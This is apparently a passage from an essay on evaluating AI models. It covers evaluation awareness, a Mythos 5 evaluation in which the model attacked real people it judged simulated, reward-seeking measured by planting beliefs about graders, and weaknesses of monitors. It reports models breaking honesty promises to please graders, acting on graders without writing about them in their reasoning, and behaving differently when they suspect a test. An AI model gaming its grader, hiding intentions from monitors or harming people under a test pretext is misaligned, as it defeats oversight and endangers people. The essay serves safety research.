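Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80 percent of test cases, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others. The measured rate of misbehavior would be 2.8 percent, but the rate in real use, where the model suspects nothing, would be 10 percent. If the two rates were swapped, the measured rate would be 8.2 percent and the real rate 1 percent. The developer therefore needs to know both rates, because knowing only that the model is often suspicious doesn't reveal whether the test understates or overstates misbehavior.

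For its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. In 43 percent of transcripts, the judge connected those signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But suspicion could make a choice more careful or more reckless, and cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

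If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a long series of clean tests could condition its developers, much as Egypt's exercises conditioned Israel, even if no one planned it. But a model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

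Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because what a model writes about being tested is only a feature, and in this case it poorly predicted what the model would say when someone asked.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

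A model may do what its developer wants because the developer wants it, or because the grader rewards it. The two kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The defender in the game with two targets had the same difficulty with imitative deception, and watching the attacker for longer did not help her.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on those beliefs. Their term "grader" also covers a monitor that watches the model after release.

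They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards some behavior f and another authority, such as the company's leadership, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then measured

R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

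where R is how often the copy does f. If the difference is positive, the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe two authorities in conflict, because when they described only one in early experiments, models guessed that everyone else agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test, or not believe it.

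To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it, in about 300 attempts per cell.

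| | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it was given any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest in nine cases out of ten. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model is honest. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise less often, probably because both discussed honesty so much. The difference between the columns is therefore more reliable than either number.

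As training went on, the o3 versions also followed the grader's preferences more on morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. This trend appeared in the average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied among them. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards had a larger effect, raising its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

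These results don't establish that any of the models planned to deceive anyone. The definition of reward-seeking covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, and the measurement can't distinguish them. The tests covered only programming, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small difference there could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that it didn't recall the new belief.

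Reading only the models' reasoning would have undercounted how often they tried to influence the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, they took such actions without writing about the grader in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader but didn't write about it.

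### Monitors trained on the model's records

Developers can train a new monitor on transcripts from the model it will watch, but someone has to label them. In the invented example, suppose reviewers check the 90 remaining shortcuts, recognize only the 10 that the model admits, and mark the other 80 as acceptable work. A monitor trained on these labels will learn to treat shortcuts as normal when the model doesn't admit them. The air force that recorded convincing decoys as real launchers had the same problem with its records.

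An ordinary test will not reveal the problem if the same reviewers also label the test data. The new monitor might flag all 10 of the shortcuts they recognized and get a perfect score, while catching only 11 percent of all the shortcuts actually taken. Collecting fresh transcripts wouldn't help either, because the monitor could be performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data that arise from its own use, and still miss most misbehavior.

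The labels have to come from something other than the features the monitor uses. In programming, a developer can often check whether the solution does what the user asked without relying on the model's reasoning. Google could estimate how many hacks were silent only because it looked for signs of hacking in the solutions. For tasks such as writing a policy report, no independent check is as good, and a reviewer may have little evidence besides what the model wrote.

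### Advantages a wartime analyst did not have

A developer can run an AI model a thousand times on one case or, as Højmark and colleagues did, train two copies that differ in a single belief. The Israeli analysts of 1973 could not rerun September with one fact changed to see whether Egypt would still attack. Training copies with different beliefs can expose even a model that fakes consistently, because it changes the model's belief about what the observer wants. The experiment works only if the model adopts the new belief and doesn't recognize it as planted. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the models suspected this and found no clear case.

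A developer also controls how the model is trained, whereas an intelligence staff has to take the enemy's aims as given. She can in principle remove the motive for deception instead of trying to detect the deception, but she can't be sure that she has succeeded. If she punishes a reward-seeking model each time it misbehaves, it may learn only that this grader punishes this behavior in this setting. A model with the right aims and one that correctly anticipates the grader get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

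Her most useful advantage may be that she can keep a monitor out of training altogether. If no reward depends on a monitor's verdicts, training doesn't directly select for behavior the monitor misses. The hidden formula in Nairobi worked for a similar reason, because participants who could not see it mostly changed the wrong things. Google's comparison run also supports the idea, since the model kept mentioning its hacks when doing so no longer affected its score.

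It is hard to keep monitors completely separate from the selection of models. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model that each take 90 shortcuts but admit to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of them, respectively. If she releases the version that sets off the fewest alarms, she picks the one that admits to 10, even though she used no monitor in training. Choosing once among five versions selects much less strongly than thousands of training steps, but a company that does this for every release repeats the selection for years. To avoid the problem, she would have to use some monitors only to find out how a model behaves and never to choose between models, which is hard to keep up when one of the candidates looks dangerous.

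### Many copies of one model

Armies and banks face many different adversaries, whereas an AI developer releases one model that may run in millions of copies. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of the ways an agent could misbehave. Against 1,000 unrelated agents, each with its own way of misbehaving, it would miss about 50. Against 1,000 copies that all misbehave in the same way, it would also miss 50 on average, but with a 95 percent chance of catching every copy and a 5 percent chance of catching none.

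A clean record is also less reassuring when it comes from copies of one model. A thousand transcripts without an alarm are then closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand, like the reports from Garbo's imaginary informants. If the monitors are copies of one model too, having them check each other's verdicts provides less assurance, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

On the other hand, one confirmed case is far more informative among copies than among unrelated agents. Germany learned little about the next spy from catching one, but a developer who catches one copy can look for the same behavior in all of them and change them all at once. Copies receive different instructions, however, and their outputs are partly random, so 1,000 copies fall somewhere between 1,000 unrelated agents and one agent repeated 1,000 times.

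A model may also know more about its monitors than a loan applicant knows about a bank's formula, because its training text can include research on monitoring and descriptions of well-known tests. A lender can replace a leaked rule, but researchers can't withdraw a published method from models that have already learned about it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a trap, and sided with the users because they expected the evaluator to approve. A developer who posed that conflict in a prompt would have recorded those models as loyal to their users.
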